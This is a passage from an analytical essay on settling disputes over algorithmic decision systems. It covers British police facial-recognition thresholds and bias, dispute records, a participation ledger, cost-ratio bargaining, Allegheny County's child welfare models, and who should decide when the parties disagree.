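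The comparison with devices works much better for a cancer detector, because the same patients face both false alarms and missed tumours, and a clinic may be able to offer them a choice of settings or an examination without the model. Even then, a survey would measure only how patients weigh the two errors, and the developer would still have to prove how often the detector makes each one.

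## Writing the disagreement down

A decision about a model rarely ends the disagreement over it. Officials leave, the developer updates the software, and two years later nobody can say which objections the decision-maker heard or why they were rejected. A dispute record is a dated document that states each side's criterion, evidence and reasons, the decision, and the events that would reopen it.

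### What goes in the record

| Field | Contents | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at stake | The model, its version and operating threshold, its use, and the alternatives, including no model | Environmental review |
| Criteria | Each side's harm definition, measure, test and acceptance threshold, and who has to prove what | New |
| Evidence | Each test, with its date and data, who ran it and who paid | Device approval files |
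| Verdicts | Whether the model passes under each criterion | New |
| Objections and replies | Each distinct objection, with a written answer | American standards bodies, environmental review |
| Decision | Who decided, when and why | Environmental review |
| Sustained objections | What objectors still maintain after the reply, in their own words | FDA staff memos |
| Expiry date | The day on which approval lapses unless someone renews it | American National Standards, which lapse after ten years without renewal |
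| Reopening conditions | Events that force a new decision before the expiry date | Partly new: environmental review required more study after significant new information, but nobody had to name the events beforehand |

Standards bodies, environmental reviewers and device regulators have no equivalent of the fields marked "new". They usually start from one criterion, which objectors then challenge. Writing out two complete criteria makes it obvious when one side has only a complaint, or when the developer has no acceptance threshold. If a model passes under both criteria or fails under both, the two sides may not need to argue about which one to use.

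Each side should write its own criterion and objections, and neither should edit the other's. As in the FDA's files, corrections should go in new, dated entries. If a field has no answer, the writer should enter "not known" or "not stated" instead of dropping the field. Readers need to be able to see when a developer never stated an acceptance threshold, because it may have picked one after seeing the results.

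Model cards and public algorithm registers record part of the disagreement. A model card is a short description of a model's intended use, test results and limits, usually written by its developer. A public algorithm register is a website on which government bodies list the systems they use. Both usually report only one criterion, as Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check did. If a model card gives error rates for each group, objectors can still use them to work out a verdict under their own criterion, but not if the developer never measured the harm they care about, such as late payments.

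### The British police case

British police try to identify unknown suspects by comparing a picture, often from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Software from Cognitec scores how closely each photograph resembles the picture and returns those that score above the match threshold in use. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, provides the system to police forces. Its *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software reports about 25,000 searches a month.

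In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person if the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the match threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

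The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the test. The reversal came out a week later, when Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported on internal police documents. From what has come out since, it is possible to fill in part of a dispute record for October 2024:

| Field | Known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
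| Decision at stake | Whether to keep the higher match threshold | Either threshold; whether anyone considered one in between |
| Police criterion | Harm: missed suspects. Measure: share of searches that return a possible match | The lowest share the police would accept |
| Critics' criterion | Harm: wrong matches that fall more on some groups. Measure: false matches by group | The largest gap the critics would accept |
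| Evidence | A laboratory test; the fall from 56% to 14% | How many of the lost leads pointed to the right person |
| Decision | The chiefs' council, after complaints from forces | Who in the council decided, and whether anyone argued against it |
| Affected people's objections | None, since the public did not know | |
| Expiry and reopening | | Whether the council set any |

Upgrading the software was another possible remedy. Police use version 5.5, while the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. If that is right, the choice in 2024 may not have been limited to a high or low threshold.

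### The verdict under each criterion

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test results. The laboratory took pictures of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the person had a photograph in the collection, and in 3,914 they did not. A false match is a search that returns somebody when the person has no photograph in the collection.

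| Match threshold | Right person found | False matches, all pictures | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Wilding and Boffey reported that, at certain settings, false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women, which fits the row for 0.80. The ratio is a poor guide by itself because it drops to about 5 at 0.70, even though false matches for Black women are seven times as common there as at 0.80.

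A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up in the search, who is usually of the same group as the person in the search picture. The Home Office and the chiefs' council would not tell the journalists which threshold police now use. But the Home Office wrote that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, and in the laboratory only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower did that.

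Neither side has published a complete criterion, so this comparison assumes that the police require the software to find at least 99% of the people who are in the database, and that the critics require false matches to show no statistically significant difference between groups. The software passes the police criterion at a setting of 0.80 or below. The laboratory found significant differences at 0.80 but considered those at 0.85 too small to count, so the software passes the critics' criterion only at 0.85 or above, and no setting in the table satisfies both.

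The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In the laboratory, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the rate of correct matches by 1.6 percentage points and cuts the rate of false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. If half the people police look for are in the database, returning to 0.80 adds, on average, about 1.6 searches with a false match for each extra person correctly found. It adds about 6 for pictures of Black women and fewer than 0.1 for pictures of white women. A police chief who looked only at the average could reasonably prefer the lower setting.

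Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes every false match from the test but creates another gap. The software then finds 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, and these differences are statistically significant. At either threshold, 0.80 or 0.90, the software would fail a rule that requires equal rates on both measures.

"No significant difference" is also a weak rule, because a small test is less likely to detect a difference than a large one. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes two studies of the force's live facial recognition cameras that differed on whether a disparity was significant. A record should therefore give the sizes of the gap and the test, and the criterion should set a maximum gap.

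Police pictures are often worse than the laboratory's, and the real database has about 100 times as many photographs, so each search has more chances to go wrong. These differences affect how to interpret the most disputed figure in the case. When the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90, the software lost about 7% of its correct matches in the laboratory, but the forces lost three-quarters of their possible matches. Either most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong people, which would support the critics, or blurred police pictures score so low that the higher threshold also removed many of the right people, which would support the forces. Police could find out by taking a few hundred cases they solved by other means and running each picture at both thresholds.

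### The reasons on each side

The forces had a serious objection to the higher threshold, which cut the share of searches producing a lead from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that means 10,500 fewer searches with a lead, and some of those leads could have identified violent offenders. Police also use the searches to identify missing and dead people. The forces complained, according to the council's documents, that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit".

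The main defence of the lower threshold is that people check the results. The Home Office said that police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer compares them again, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. These safeguards were in place before the test. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

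The Home Office also points out that it commissioned the test. After the results, police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to check the safeguards. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the minister, Sarah Jones, said that the Home Office provided the system, and that police forces, as its users, had to assure themselves that they were meeting their equality duty.

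The critics had read this defence when they made their objections, so a record should list them as sustained:

- Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London force's use of facial recognition: "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".
- Four of the officials who oversee local forces, in a statement from their association, the APCC (2025): "Policing cannot be left to mark its own homework."
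- Charlie Whelton of the campaign group Liberty: "For too long, police forces have set the terms".

Fussey objects to the balance of errors, which a different threshold could change. The other two object to who decides, and the police could not meet that objection by choosing a better threshold in private. The oversight officials accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". They also complained that nobody had told the affected communities about failures known for some time. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not heard about them either, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

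The laboratory did not test human review, so the defence depended on how officers behave in practice. The inspectorate reported on this in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted without looking for enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. These findings weaken the defence but don't refute it, because most officers may still catch most errors. Judging the defence requires knowing the share of false matches that reviewers reject, and that figure is missing. A lack of reported wrongful arrests is no substitute, especially if, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch says, police are not logging their searches.

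### The replacement algorithm and the rules in 2026

The replacement comes from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm found every person and made no false matches at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. At those thresholds it passes both of the criteria assumed above, at least on the laboratory's good-quality pictures. Outside that range it makes errors, and its results differ between groups. At 7,727, for example, it finds 97.4% of Asian people but 92.5% of Black people.

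A better algorithm could remove most of the conflict, but only if police keep its settings within the right range. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves later changes to the settings for the police to consider "as a matter of operational policy". The chiefs' council could therefore repeat its private decision of 2024 with the new software. A dispute record could prevent this by stating the permitted range and requiring the dispute to be reopened if the settings move outside it.

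The replacement software is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in use in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says forces can start using it in 2027. If the October 2024 decision had been set to expire in December 2026, the council would now have to justify another year with the old software, with the inspectors' findings in front of it.

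The same announcement promises independent testing for bias, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) confirms that the government intends to legislate, but its plans do not yet include a limit on false matches in searches of custody photographs. For live cameras, Essex Police cites a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned, so a numerical limit is feasible.

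### Turning a concern into a test that runs again

A written promise to fix a problem can fail unnoticed when the developer updates the model. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger to prevent this. The ledger is a machine-readable log that links what people contributed to what the developer changed and to a test of whether the change worked.

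Mushkani gives the example of a city that uses an image generator to consult residents about a waterfront. Residents notice that its pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would handle their concern like this:

1. A community representative, called a steward, records the concern, along with the terms on which the residents allow others to use it and what they are paid.
2. The developers change the software and link the change to that entry.
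3. They also add a test, made up of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the residents helped to define.
4. They run the test on the current version and record the result.
5. They run it again on every later version. If one fails, the steward can issue a "capability voucher", which pauses the image generator until the developers fix the problem and it passes.

Because their test caught the fault, the residents can then earn credits, which the city may convert into payment. Each log entry includes a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor can detect later changes. In the police case, the laboratory's test on pictures of Black women could become a log entry, to be run again whenever anyone changes the software or the threshold.

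The ledger records what developers say they changed and why, but this does not prove that a resident's comment caused the change. Developers can also leave out contributions they would rather not acknowledge. To make that harder, stewards could co-sign changes or block a release that has no linked test. The voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to be bound by it, through its own release controls or a contract with its supplier.

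The proposal is almost untested. Mushkani wrote a template for the entries and checked that sample entries fitted it, but he has not reported a trial in a working public service. He also examined documents from four urban planning projects, and had co-written the research on at least three. None fully explained how particular contributions led to particular changes, and only one stated what it paid participants. These gaps support his claim that records are poor, but they do not show that a ledger would give residents more influence.

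An organisation can adopt the rerun test without the rest. The claimants' check on late payments, for example, needs only a fixed procedure, an acceptance threshold and someone responsible for repeating it after each update. The vouchers are harder to adopt because they transfer power, which is also why they would matter most to people who have only had an advisory role.

### What a record costs

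An honest record can help someone sue. If the chiefs' council had written in 2024 that it knew about the bias and accepted it for the sake of more leads, a person wrongly questioned could have used that record in court. Lawyers may therefore advise clients to write less, or to write too vaguely to be useful. But silence is risky too. The council's documents reached journalists anyway, and a British public body has a legal duty to consider equality. In 2020, as Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* recounts, an appeal court ruled that South Wales Police had used live cameras unlawfully. One reason was that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. Private companies without such a duty have more to lose from candour. A regulator could reduce the penalty for problems that a company recorded and reported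 promptly, while still letting injured people use the record in court.

If a test is published in full, a developer can tune a model to pass its exact prompts or photographs without fixing the underlying fault. Even without tuning, a test loses value with repeated use, and the laboratory has now tested three companies' algorithms on pictures of the same 401 volunteers. The record can state the measure and the acceptance threshold in full while an independent body keeps some test cases secret and replaces them regularly. Objectors can also game a system. Mushkani expects some people to submit poor tests to earn credits, and suggests paying only for tests that stay in use and affect a verdict.

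Some secrecy is justified. Claimants who describe their debts or illnesses may not want their names in a public file, and a company may have trade secrets. Mushkani would let contributors use pseudonyms and would keep sensitive material out of the ledger, in files that only auditors could read. The case for hiding an operating threshold is weaker. Someone whose custody photograph is already in the database could do little with the threshold, and Essex Police has published three settings at which the laboratory tested the force's live cameras.

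People may still fill in the record without anyone reading it. Mushkani warns that organisations may concentrate on completing the fields instead of sharing power. Environmental impact statements of several hundred pages have the same weakness, so a dispute record should be short, perhaps five pages with the data attached. It also needs a reader who can act on it, so the person who approves the model should sign the page with the verdicts and sustained objections, and a copy should go to the regulator on the same day. In Britain, sending that copy would have told the data protection regulator about the bias in the autumn of 2024, more than a year before it found out.

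## Choosing terms of settlement

Two sides can settle without agreeing on a pass-fail criterion, because each only has to prefer the terms to no deal. A developer that worries mainly about missed cases and a claimants' group that worries mainly about wrong flags may accept the same model setting for different reasons.

### When a bargain exists

In the invented example of 10,000 applicants, 700 have a real problem with their application. The strict setting misses 420 of these problems and raises 372 wrong flags, while the lenient setting misses 140 and raises 1,860. Let *w* be the number of wrong flags that do as much harm as one missed problem. The developer, whose *w* is 8, prefers the lenient setting but would much rather have the strict one than no model. The claimants should accept the strict setting over no model if 420*w* + 372 is less than 700*w*, which is true when *w* is above 1.33.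 If their *w* is 3, for example, the strict setting does as much harm as 1,632 wrong flags and no model does as much as 2,100, so the two sides could agree on the strict setting. If the claimants' *w* were above 3.32 (1,860 ÷ 560), they would also prefer the lenient setting to no model, and the two sides would have to negotiate over which setting to use.

At w = 1, neither setting is acceptable, because by the claimants' calculation both do more harm than having no model. The two sides then have to improve the model, change what happens to the people it flags, or do without it.

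These calculations assume that there will be no model unless the two sides agree. If the agency can launch at the lenient setting anyway, claimants with a ratio of 1 gain by accepting the strict setting, which cuts the harm from 2,000 to 792. They would still rather have no model, so the agency should not describe them as supporters of the model, and the dispute record should include that preference.

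### Why splitting the difference works badly

A mediator who averages the two sides' cost ratios gives the developer an advantage, because a ratio has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero, so the developer can always exaggerate more. With ratios of 8 and 1, the average is 4.5, which favors the strict setting, the best choice for any ratio between 1.33 and 5.31. If the developer claims a ratio of 10 instead, the average rises to 5.5 and the lenient setting becomes the best choice. The claimants can bring the average down to 5 by claiming a ratio of 0, but the developer can then raise it back to 5.5 by claiming 11.

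The average also depends on how the two sides write their numbers. A developer that would accept 10 wrong flags to avoid one missed case values a wrong flag at 0.1 missed cases, while the claimants value it at 1. Those two figures average 0.55, which is a cost ratio of 1.8 and points to the strict setting, so the same opinions can produce two different answers. A number in the middle may also be acceptable to no one. The honest average of 4.5 leads to a setting that claimants with a ratio of 1 consider worse than no model.

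Averaging is less harmful when the figures come from surveys that neither side controls, or when so little is at stake that a quick answer matters more than a good one. Otherwise the two sides do better to list the options, strike out any that either side finds worse than no deal, and bargain over the rest. Either side can still exaggerate its objections, but one that rejects every option may lose a deal it wanted.

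### The available terms

| Terms | When they fit | How they fail |
|---|---|---|
| A joint test | The sides dispute a fact, and the answer would change what one of them accepts | The loser rejects the result, or the dispute was about values all along |
| The stricter of two thresholds | The model can meet both at little cost | Each side adds limits until nothing passes |
| A limit for every group beside the average | Errors fall mainly on some groups | The groups are too small to test |
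| Different settings for different places | Each place bears the results of its own choice | People get different treatment because of their address |
| A time-limited pilot with an agreed stopping rule | Only real use can answer the question, and the agency can undo the harm | The pilot quietly becomes permanent |
| Opt-out | People can refuse without a penalty | They never see the notice, or refusing makes them look guilty |
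| Human review | Reviewers have time, extra information and the power to overrule | They approve every flag, or ignore the model |
| A softer consequence | Most of the harm comes from what follows a flag | The consequence hardens later |
| A different use of the model | The predictions can serve an aim that both sides share | The old use continues beside the new one |
| No deployment | No other terms beat the present process for both sides | The present process is worse, and nobody improves it |

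A joint test is worth running only if some plausible result would change somebody's mind. If the developer expects the strict setting to raise 250 wrong flags in current use and the claimants expect 372, a recount can settle the matter, because claimants with a ratio of 1 would accept fewer than 280 wrong flags for the same number of problems found. J. Nathan Matias and Megan Price call it "equipoise" when people who disagree commit to a shared process and accept its outcome, according to *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that Price directs. They concede that such tests may not end a dispute, but expect them to give negotiators a more accurate picture of the system.

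Adopting the stricter threshold works when both sides want to limit the same error, but it often fails when they want to limit opposite errors. Suppose the claimants require the model to flag at most 5% of blameless applicants, and the developer requires it to find at least 60% of the problems. At its strict setting, the model flags 4% of blameless applicants but finds only 40% of the problems. At its lenient setting, it finds 80% of the problems but flags 20% of blameless applicants. Neither setting meets both requirements, so adopting them both means rejecting the model.

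A separate limit for each group addresses bad results that an overall average can hide. The strict setting's 4%, for example, could be the average of 3% among 8,300 blameless applicants and 12% among another 1,000. But each added group gives the model another chance to fail by luck. If a model is within the limit for all 20 groups, but each independent test has a 5% chance of failing it anyway, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The two sides should therefore name a few groups in advance, with reasons, and collect enough cases for each.

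By late 2023, child welfare agencies in at least 11 American states had adopted models that predict risks to children, while Oregon had dropped its model in 2022, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* This variation lets each area follow its own values and lets researchers compare the results. It does little for someone whose neighbours favour a much higher cost ratio, since few people can move to an area with a different operating threshold.

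The stopping rule for a pilot should be a number that staff can count during the pilot. The agency could agree to stop if the strict setting produces 52 wrong flags among the first 1,000 applicants. A model that performs as it did in the tests, with about 37 wrong flags per 1,000, would reach 52 by chance only about 1% of the time, while a model that produces twice as many wrong flags would almost always reach it. Amsterdam, by contrast, ended its pilot model because it lacked a certainty that no pilot could have provided. However, counting wrong flags cannot detect rare harms, and a pilot still puts its participants at risk while others learn from the results.

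Developers often offer human review because it leaves the model unchanged, but its value depends on how reviewers use the scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When a score contradicted their own view, they explained it away by saying that the model gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that staff will defer to the model, but it undermines a developer's promise of better decisions, because the scores cannot help staff find more cases if staff do not act on them.

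### Making a flag less harmful

Suppose the claimants' ratio is 1 because a flag brings a home visit. The agency offers to send a letter asking for the missing papers instead, and the claimants consider a wrong letter a fifth as bad as a wrong visit. One missed case is now as bad as five wrong letters, so their ratio rises from 1 to 5. Counted in wrong letters, the harm is:

| No model | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
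|---|---|---|
| 700 × 5 = 3,500 | 420 × 5 + 372 = **2,472** | 140 × 5 + 1,860 = 2,560 |

The claimants' first choice is now the strict setting, which they had rejected, although the model's accuracy has not changed. The lenient setting is only 88 letters worse, equivalent to about 18 wrong visits. The developer still wants the lenient setting and might get it by offering something the claimants value more, such as a promise to keep paying people while the agency checks their papers.

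Letters may uncover less than visits do, and if they resolved fewer than 75 of the 280 problems that the strict setting finds, the claimants should go back to preferring no model. Letters may also lead to visits. Even if letters work as well as visits, the deal stops being worthwhile for the claimants once more than about 55% of the wrong letters lead to a visit. The terms should therefore limit what the agency may do after a letter, and someone should count how often it goes further.

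### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has two models that make similar predictions, but it attaches very different consequences to them. Child welfare staff have used the first since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. State law requires staff to investigate all reports of abuse or severe neglect, so the model matters only for other reports, such as those about ordinary neglect. The model estimates how likely the county is to remove a child from the family within two years.

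The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, worked with HRDAG to audit the tool and published the results in 2023. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* describes how a worker may search the cupboards during an investigation, then inspect and photograph the undressed children without the parent in the room. Scores run from 0 to 20, and staff see only the highest score of any child in the household. A score of 18 or more generally makes an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor overrides it. One of the developers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, told ABA Journal that the tool "is advisory only", which describes the lower scores fairly but understates the effect of the highest.

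The auditors calculated from the county's 2010 to 2014 records that the tool would have labelled about 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. They found that other ways of building the model or showing its scores could have reduced such gaps with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They also objected to the use of facts that a family cannot change, such as a past stay in the county jail. Another objection was to the use of records from public mental health services, which leave out people who pay for private care. Youth Today reported that using these services could raise a child's score by as much as three points.

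ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) acknowledges that the auditors could measure the effects of only one version of the tool, 2.1. Because the records predate the tool, the figures show what the tool would have recommended, not what staff would have decided. The gap in flags, 33% against 20%, does not show how many of the flags were wrong.

The ACLU asked the county and the developers to comment on a draft and got no answer. But the county told reporters that it had used data linked to disability because they help predict removal (Fortune, 2023), and that it had updated the algorithm several times, sometimes taking such data out (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2023). Putnam-Hornstein said she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computer, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. The lawyer for one couple with disabilities, whose baby the county had taken,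 said the Justice Department had opened an investigation into possible discrimination in February 2023.

The county's best answer is Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarises work the department commissioned from Stanford researchers. After the county adopted the tool, staff investigated fewer low-risk reports and more high-risk ones. The gap between Black and white children shrank by 32% in investigations and disappeared in removals, though neither change was statistically significant. A second study of the county, using another method, found statistically significant reductions of 46% in the investigation gap and 73% in the removal gap. In a randomised trial of a similar model in a Colorado county, the gap in investigations halved.

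The Stanford team compared 2015 and 2016 with the period from October 2019 to March 2021, so the pandemic and other policy changes could explain part of the difference. The Colorado trial is stronger evidence because chance decided where the model was used. These results are consistent with the audit because the auditors compared the tool with other possible versions of it, while the evaluators compared decisions made with the tool to earlier decisions made without it. The tool can be fairer than unaided staff but less fair than it could easily be. Staff may also have corrected some of its faults, since *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding it.

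If the auditors are right that a less unequal design would be almost as accurate, the county could have settled that part of the dispute without giving up much. The county and the auditors could test this together by running the current version and the auditors' alternatives on the same recent reports. The tool learns from removals, which the county itself requests, so the test would not satisfy critics who think the county removes too many children of poor or disabled parents. They would not accept a past removal as proof that the child was in danger.

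### Hello Baby

The second model looks for families to help. Hello Baby offers support to every family with a newborn and sends its most intensive offers to the 5% with the highest predicted risk that the county will remove the child by age three. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, tested it on 13,155 births. Of the roughly 658 children in the top 5%, the county later removed 19.9%, or about 131. They made up 54% of all the removals. (The paper swaps the names of these two measures, calling the first recall and the second precision.)

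By this measure, the model is wrong about four families for every one it is right about. Many people would find that intolerable if a flag led to an investigation. Eubanks (2018), whose book *Automating Inequality* covers the screening tool, called it unacceptable that 30% of the tool's highest-risk cases proved baseless. The two figures measure different things, but they show how much a tolerable error rate depends on what a flag does. A family that Hello Baby wrongly flags gets an offer it may not need and can turn down. Vaithianathan and colleagues consider this unlikely to hurt the family, and see the main drawback as the loss of a place that a needier family could have used.

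Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, compare the two programmes by asking how well a model must perform to be worth having, how well it can perform with the available data, and how bad its errors are. Both models depend on patchy public records that over-represent poor families. The screening tool needs excellent performance, because a wrong flag can lead to a family being unjustly separated and a missed case can lead to a child's death. Hello Baby needs only moderate performance, because families it misses can still use the services open to everyone. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the county could have foreseen the mismatch between the performance the screening tool needs and what its data allow before it built anything.

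Their grids organise judgements and do not measure harm, but their judgement about the consequences of errors is persuasive. Their history is less persuasive. They present Hello Baby as the safer idea that the county turned to after the screening tool had done harm and failed to produce value. The county's evaluation contradicts the claim that the tool failed. The department also began developing Hello Baby in 2016, the year it launched the screening tool, and it still uses both. A new use settles a dispute only if it replaces the old one, so parents who object to the screening tool have gained nothing in that dispute from the gentler programme.

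Hello Baby avoided one of the auditors' complaints. Its developers left out health records because the county holds them only for people who use public services, but the model still uses homelessness, criminal justice and child protection records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the concern that appearing in public records is mostly a sign of poverty, so the screening tool subjects poor families to more scrutiny when the same data could be used to support them. Hello Baby addresses that concern only as long as its support stays separate from the scrutiny.

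Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County* reports that some critics fear the county will one day use the scores in child protection. In *Hello Baby*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services responds that the programme is not affiliated with child protective services. Even so, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023) acknowledged that new mothers with complex needs often hesitate to ask for help if they think it may involve the child welfare system. An offer can therefore frighten the people it is meant to help, so a wrong flag can do some harm, though not much.

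The opt-out is also in dispute. Parents learn about the programme at the hospital and receive a postcard to send back if they do not want the county to score them. Putnam-Hornstein called the process "truly voluntary from start to finish" (TalkPoverty, 2019). The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, argues that one of the county's own ethics reviews strongly suggests that including people by default is unethical (NCCPR, 2022). Both have a point, because a family receives services only if it agrees but is scored unless it opts out. Asking for consent first would resolve the objection, though some of the families in most trouble might never reply.

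No one yet knows whether the help works. Hello Baby began as a pilot in September 2020 and is now fully operational, but Vaithianathan and colleagues, two of whom receive funding from the county, wrote in 2025 that the next step was still to evaluate it. If a flag does no harm, that is a good reason to tolerate errors, but the county also needs evidence of a benefit to justify scoring every newborn's family. With an agreed end date for the pilot, someone would have had to look for that evidence.

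### Doing without the model

Objectors without a veto can sometimes get a model suspended or abandoned by publishing a test of it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found that large audits were highly effective at getting organisations to abandon algorithms. Many organisations cited Gender Shades, an audit of racial and gender gaps in the accuracy of commercial facial recognition, when they suspended sale or use of the technology.

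For claimants with a ratio of 1, not deploying the model is right if the agency can neither soften the flag nor improve the model, and if the present process does less harm. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's human services department, doubts that the present process does less harm. She told reporters that workers should not have to make some 15,000 screening decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. The ACLU reports that people affected by the tool have suggested alternatives that need no model, including better hiring, training and working conditions for staff and changes to state law. An agreement not to deploy should include such commitments, with a budget and a date, because otherwise the agreement does nothing for the people whom the present process fails.

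## Deciding when no terms are agreed

If the two sides reject every available compromise, someone has to decide for them. Whoever decides will either have a stake in the result or know less than they do about some part of the dispute.

### Who could have the last word

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability | Speed | Power to enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Much about the model, less about its effects | None | To owners and customers | Days | Full, over its own product | Waymo's recall over school buses |
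| Buyer or deployer | Sees real cases, may lack test data | Little | To voters, if it is a public body | Weeks to months | Can end its own use | American cities and licence-plate cameras |
| Elected body | General | From the developer, but not from party politics | To voters | Often years | High | Britain's law on self-driving vehicles |
| Regulator | Expert, but relies on developers' data | Moderate | To ministers and courts | Months to years | High within its field | The FDA and the Maestro implant |
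| Independent panel or arbitrator | Depends on its members | Depends on who pays and appoints them | Weak | Weeks to months | Only what the parties or a law grant it | Meta's Oversight Board |
| Court | Learns from the parties | High | To higher courts | Usually years, but days for an urgent order | High | The Dutch SyRI case |
| Affected people, through a veto | Much about the harm, less about error rates | None | Weak, unless they elect their representatives | Varies | Can block a model but not improve it | Aboriginal landowners in Australia |

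The developer and the affected people are both parties to the dispute, so neither can judge it impartially. But they hold most of the facts, which any outsider has to get from one side or the other.

Courts are the most independent decision-makers, but they often rule on a narrower question than the one in dispute. SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined official records to flag people for possible benefit and tax fraud. Campaign groups sued in 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The ruling ended the system, but the court did not say what error rate would have been acceptable.

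A panel can be faster, but it may lack the power to change the criteria in dispute. Meta, which owns Facebook, must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but may reject the board's advice on policy. A benefits panel with the same powers could overturn a wrong flag on one applicant but could not change the operating threshold that caused it.

The parties can also ask an arbitrator to choose one side's final offer without changing it, as American baseball does in salary disputes. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so each side has less reason to exaggerate than it would if the arbitrator split the difference. Each offer should be a complete set of terms, because an arbitrator who compares only cost ratios may favour whichever ratio looks more moderate on the scale used.

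No single body does well on every count, so dividing the work can help. Experts whom both sides trust can measure the error rates, a court can rule out illegal options, and an elected body, or a regulator acting on its instructions, can choose among the rest.

### Who gets a kidney

The United States divided the work in roughly this way when it rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. A computer ranks the patients who could receive each kidney. Kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, ran the system for the government. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes research on the case by David Robinson, who later wrote a book about it, *Voices in the Code*.

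Under the old rules, a young donor's kidney could go to an older patient with only a few years to live, while a young patient got an older donor's kidney and later needed another. UNOS began rewriting the rules in 2003 and held several public debates. A 2008 proposal aimed to add as many years of life as possible, which put younger patients ahead across the board.

The next proposal reserved the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest for the 20% of patients likely to live longest. For the other 80% of kidneys, it gave priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. One patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition, objected that favouring the young would put the patient lower on the list for having kept their kidneys working longer through healthy habits. The federal government argued that matching by age broke the Age Discrimination Act, and UNOS dropped the age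 matching.

The new rule took effect in December 2014. It kept the priority for patients with the longest predicted survival, but only for the best fifth of kidneys. For most other kidneys, it ranked patients largely by waiting time. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them. Age still matters, because the survival prediction uses it along with diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants.

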